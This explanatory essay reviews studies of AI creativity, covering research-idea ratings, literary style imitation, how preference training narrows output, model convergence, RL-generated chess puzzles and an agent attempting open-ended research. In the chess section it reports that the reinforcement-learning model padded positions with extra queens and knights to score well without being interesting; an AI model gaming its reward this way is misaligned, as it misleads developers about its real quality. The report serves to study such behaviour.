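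The highest scores are also weak evidence because they depend heavily on luck. Human ideas received about 2.4 reviews each, and their individual overall ratings had a standard deviation of 1.90. If all 49 human ideas had been equally good and reviewers had disagreed at random, the ideas' average scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 1.2, close to the actual 1.16. The reviews therefore hardly distinguish the best human idea from the rest. Scores for the automatically ranked AI ideas varied a little more than chance would predict, but their top score is probably inflated too.

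The agent's many attempts helped less than one might expect because most of its ideas were duplicates. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely a program's representations of two texts' meanings align, with a maximum of 1. Only about 200 of 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model to avoid repeating them. If idea quality were normally distributed, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would be expected to lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the best of 200.

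### The same ideas after months of work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings predicted good research. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 by people and 24 by AI, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote a short paper on each. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

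| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects this difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Among the eight randomly chosen projects that the paper presents in full, the best human idea scored 5.3 overall and the best AI idea scored 5.0.

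Most of the drop seems to come from reviewers having more information after the experiments. Beforehand, they often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high costs. For six AI ideas, the researchers had used an automatic evaluation instead of an expensive study with human participants. This made the projects less convincing, but excluding these six did not change the conclusion.

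Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated, and for AI ideas the correlation between excitement scores was moderately negative. This matters more for peak performance than the change in average scores, because funding only the AI proposals rated most exciting would probably not have produced the best projects. All the ideas concerned prompting and came from a 2024 model, so the result may not hold for other research or for current models.

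### Short passages of literary prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both got 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content.

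In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from this prompt alone. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had to emulate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between AI and human passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The table shows the approximate share of comparisons that the AI passage won, converted from the study's odds ratios.

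| AI and readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted, trained writers | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted, general readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 80% | 70% |

Trained writers clearly preferred the human passages when the AI was only prompted, but after fine-tuning even they slightly preferred the AI's prose. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the fine-tuned text had fewer of the clichés that trained readers disliked. The amount of text by an author made little difference.

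Fine-tuning on novels also trains a model to imitate, so imitation alone can't explain why the prompted models wrote generic prose. More likely, these models had learned a house style in their later training, and fine-tuning on one distinctive author replaced it. Chiang expected a program that mimics one writer to produce derivative work. The fine-tuned models' passages are derivative by design, but readers often thought them better written than trained writers' attempts at the same exercise.

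The study does not show that a model exceeded the authors it learned from, because nobody compared the quality of the AI's passages with that of the authors' original passages. Readers saw the originals only when they judged style. Each fine-tuned model supplied just one passage, so the results describe ordinary output rather than the best of many attempts. The 450-word passages, written from a given outline, also don't test whether a model can keep a plot and characters coherent over the hundreds of pages of a novel.

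General readers were more evenly split in a larger sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of over 86,000 participants preferred the AI's passages to those written by people.

### Why preference training narrows output

Raters tend to prefer familiar text, and preference training passes this bias on to the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove it, because the raters really do prefer these responses.

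A short calculation shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Suppose a response y has true quality q(y), the base model gives it probability p(y), and raters' scores include a bonus for familiarity:

score(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

Preference training usually balances this score against a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best solution is then

new probability of y ∝ p(y) × exp(score(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

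If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their probabilities to a higher power. This is like lowering the temperature to β/(α + β), but for whole responses instead of single tokens. Suppose a base model begins a story in three equally good ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. When α equals β, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. When α is four times β, they become 97%, 3% and nearly 0%.

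Sampling at a temperature of 1 therefore no longer gives the variety of the original text. Unusual work can become rare even if it is as good as familiar work, and a rater who dislikes unusual work will make it even rarer.

Experiments suggest that preference training is a major cause of lost variety. According to the review in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity while preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, each got answers that all had the same meaning. This may be an improvement on factual questions, so the figure is weak evidence about stories. The same review reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a story cliché involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. The choice of training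 examples can therefore narrow a model's fiction too.

Loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' outputs were more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning could correct both too little and too much variety.

A narrower range may be good for a user who wants one reliable answer, but it can be worse for someone who can choose among several. If preference training raises the mean score of a model's stories by 3 points but halves the standard deviation from 10 to 5, a single story from the trained model is better on average than one from the original model, but the best of three stories is better on average when they come from the original model.

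### Whether different models converge

Models from different companies may also write similarly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor rather than two. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, appeared occasionally, but most of these came from five models that tended to offer a list. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

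Schaeffer and colleagues also objected more generally to how the original study measured convergence. The study counted two responses as very similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.8, and compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than a metaphor and a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. In the original data, pairs from the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some convergence remains.

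The duplicate count by Si and colleagues has a similar weakness. They compared every new idea with all the earlier ones, so there were many chances for false matches. They used a different program to measure similarity and chose the threshold after reading examples, so the size of the error is unclear.

The Hivemind study also had no human responses for comparison. If 1,000 people wrote a metaphor about time, many would probably choose a river too. Without knowing what share of people would, nobody can tell how much variety the models have lost.

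### Ways to recover variety

The simplest remedy, which needs no further training, is to ask for variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked for one joke tends to return the most typical one, but asking for several encourages it to include less typical jokes.

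Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of responses. This counts against the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that developers would have to change how they train models to get more variety. *Artificial Hivemind* based this claim on the failure of a sampling method called min-p to help, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p may not increase variety at all.

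Developers can also encourage variety during training, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several methods. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many different valid answers to the same request. DivPO favours good but rare responses when choosing training examples, and CRPO also scores responses for novelty and surprise.

More variety improves the best output only if some of the new outputs are good and someone can find them. A model could increase its measured diversity with irrelevant metaphors or misspelled words. A useful test of these methods would therefore be to select the best of, say, 20 outputs produced with the method and the best of 20 produced without it, using the same selector for both, and have judges compare the two.

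### Chess puzzles at the edge of the data

Chess puzzles offer a rare chance to measure unusual creative work automatically. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained models on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles and looked for positions with a single, counter-intuitive winning solution. A position scored highly for counter-intuitiveness mainly if the chess engine Stockfish had to search deeply to find the solution. The team tuned this measure on examples that people had labelled.

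Only 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles met both conditions. A model that had learned to imitate the whole collection did much worse:

| Source | Legal positions | Unique solution | Unique and counter-intuitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lichess puzzles | 100% | 95.3% | 2.14% |
| Model trained by imitation | 99.1% | 23.4% | 0.22% |
| Best of four imitation models | 97.6% | 27.8% | 0.40% |

The imitation model produced positions that looked like real chess positions but often missed the exact arrangement that makes a solution unique. A single misplaced pawn can spoil a puzzle. Because the model failed to match the data, it fell short of even the average it would have reached under Proposition 1.

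Reinforcement learning with a reward for unique and counter-intuitive puzzles raised the rate of such puzzles to 2.5%, slightly above that of the training data. At first, the model kept producing the same high-scoring puzzle. Feng and colleagues then rewarded only puzzles that differed enough from earlier ones, and variety increased during training. They also had to stop the model from adding extra queens and knights, which made positions look complicated without making them interesting.

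Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. A program chose the Lichess and reinforcement learning puzzles by taking the highest-scoring examples from one million of each, with the same mix of themes. The third set came from the booklet, whose puzzles were generated by several AI methods and picked by experienced players from a ranked shortlist. The fourth came from books on chess puzzles.

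| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lichess, chosen automatically | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| AI booklet, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |

The comparison with Lichess is the best evidence here that a model's top work can exceed the top of its training data, because the same selector chose from a million candidates on each side. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the selector used the measure the model was trained to maximise. But the players' own ratings also favoured the model on everything except realism, where Lichess did better.

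The booklet scored slightly higher than the books for creativity, but the difference is well within the spread of the ratings. The rise from 2.10 to 2.48 can't be credited to the model alone, because people chose the booklet's puzzles and some of those puzzles came from other methods.

Three well-known experts, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, later reviewed the booklet. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers asked them to pick their favourite puzzles and explain the appeal. The experts praised the puzzles' creativity and beauty, but they knew that the puzzles came from AI and saw only a curated selection, with no human puzzles mixed in. Avni had also written one of the books that supplied the criteria for a creative puzzle. Their praise shows that the system can produce excellent puzzles, but not how often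 it does so or whether the best human composers do better.

### Research papers that their judges knew well

Whole research projects require many creative choices in a row. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agent had six days for each, $3,000 in credits for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

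They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, and both authors were impressed by its literature review. But the data and experiments were poorly chosen, the conclusions went beyond the evidence, and the writing was hard to follow. One author said that making a general negative claim from a few failed signals was "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A run of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems.

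The agent's main difficulty doesn't seem to have been a lack of initial ideas, since its first hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with. It began each project with its most ambitious idea, abandoned it after small and unreliable tests, and ended up with a weaker one. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It left more than half of its credits unspent in both projects.

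The authors judged the papers knowing that AI had written them, and they may have favoured their own approach, so their scores could be somewhat harsh. Two papers are also a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. But after months of work on the same question, the judges could recognise a superficial answer that an ordinary reviewer might have accepted.

Positive results from ordinary peer review can give a very different impression. Kirgis and colleagues mention that a paper by an AI system from the company Sakana passed the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop. The system's developers disclosed that they had submitted three manuscripts and one passed, but other developers may report only their successes.

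### How well judges recognise the best work

Even expert judges disagree a great deal. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each research idea into two groups and compared which ideas each group placed in the top or bottom quarter. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement was higher at two AI conferences, at 66.0% in a NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR, probably because finished papers are easier to judge than ideas. Kirgis and colleagues note that in the NeurIPS experiments, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

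Trained writers agreed with each other about the quality of prose more than general readers did. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For passages produced by prompting, kappa for quality was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. For passages produced after fine-tuning, it was 0.67 among the writers and 0.12 among general readers.

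Low agreement among readers is less of a problem for comparing averages than for finding the best work. With hundreds of readers and many passages, individual tastes largely cancel out, so even a small average preference can be real. But an editor picking one story from 100 relies on a single person's taste. If readers disagree about nearly every pair of stories, the editor's favourite may be only slightly better than a random choice by anyone else's standards.

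Language models are not yet an obvious replacement for human judges. Si and colleagues tested five automatic methods on the research ideas, whose agreement with the human reviewers ranged from 43.3% to 53.3%, about as good as guessing. The models they used are old, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews of papers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. An automatic judge with this bias would select competent work over original work.

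The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues provided identified many of the weaknesses that the human authors later criticised. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. If such reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use their scores for reinforcement learning, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.
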